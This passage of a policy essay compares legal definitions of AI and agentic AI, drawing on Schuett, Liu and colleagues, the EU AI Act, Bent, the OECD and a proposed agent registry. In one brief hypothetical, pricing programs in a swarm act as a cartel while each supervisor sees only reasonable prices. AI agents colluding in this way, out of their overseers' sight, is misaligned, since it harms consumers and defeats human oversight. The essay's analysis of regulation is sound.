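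The capabilities Schuett defines also give mixed results for the four hypothetical systems. "Automated decision-making" means making decisions without human involvement. It misses the persuader because, as he notes, it leaves out systems that only make suggestions. For very advanced AI he proposes "recursive self-improvement", an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". This covers the self-directed learner, but arguably also a coding agent that keeps useful notes, and it leaves "agent" undefined.

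The framework of Liu and colleagues relies on a risk score, which rates a system as high risk if it has long-term memory or no real-time oversight. Read literally, the framework would rate all four hypothetical systems as high risk, so it covers more of them than most of the definitions do. But it would also rate a thermostat as high risk, because nobody supervises it in real time. The framework avoids this absurd result only because organisations apply it to systems they already regard as agentic AI.

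It could also underrate some groups. A multi-agent system receives the highest risk tier among its members, so if every pricing program in a swarm had a supervisor and scored low, the swarm would score low too. Each supervisor might see a reasonable price and not notice that the programs were acting as a cartel.

### The case for one stable term

Schuett answers several objections, including that many legal terms are vague and courts cope with them. He replies that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is near the extreme, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. He doesn't dispute some scholars' view that judges would solve it better, and attributes the disagreement partly to legal tradition, since lawyers from civil law countries, like him, tend to prefer definitions in statutes.

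Another objection is that the EU uses a single definition of AI. The revised version of Schuett's paper calls the term "AI" in the 2021 draft of the AI Act an "empty shell", because the draft's real content was in its lists of techniques and high-risk applications. The final Act only partly supports him. Its heaviest duties still depend largely on how people use a system, much as he recommended, but its definition has no list of techniques, and the broad wording now covers agents, which the Act never mentions. That flexibility was the only requirement that Schuett thought the term "AI" clearly met.

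People who want one stable term also have reasons beyond any single law. Bent describes two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference. One connects language models to make medical decisions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to train agents to play hide and seek. Readers can't compare results on "agents" if the word means both. Bent also worries that policymakers will adopt obsolete definitions, and asks standards bodies and regulators to use more precise terms. The OECD similarly calls conceptual precision "essential for effective, well-informed governance".

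The best answer to Schuett may be that lawmakers who want to regulate the causes of harm must first know what they are, which takes many years of incident records collected under the same definition. According to PPC Land, the OECD's paper calls for indicators that track incidents, investment and the use of agents across countries. If each country counted a different set of capabilities, or changed its set every year, nobody could tell whether accidents were becoming more common.

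Registration needs a stable category too. The article on systems with no identifiable developer borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars to propose six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over a system's life, and suspension. An aviation authority can run a register because everyone knows what an aircraft is, and the owner has to register before anyone knows what harm the aircraft might do. A register of AI agents would need a similarly clear category, broad enough to include the self-directed learner before it caused any harm.

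Schuett could accept a stable term for records and registers, since he objects to using one to set the scope of burdensome rules. The term could then be fairly broad, because a developer whose system was wrongly included would only have to fill in a form. Heavier duties could depend on what a system can do and how much damage it could cause. But a system missing from the register might never be examined closely enough to reveal those risks, so even a light duty would need wording that covers the persuader.
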